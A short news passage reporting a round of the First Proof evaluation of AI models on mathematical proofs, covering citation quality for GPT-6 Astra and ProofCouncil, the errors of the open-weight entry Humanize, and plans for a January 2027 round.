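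According to First Proof, the leading models cited earlier work substantially better than before, but referees still found adequate citations in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers and seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative scores for exposition.

Humanize was the first entry built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. All of its answers contained major errors, and the reviewers judged it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, one of the two public models the organizers tried in February. First Proof plans to test open-weight and frontier systems separately in its fourth round, in January 2027.
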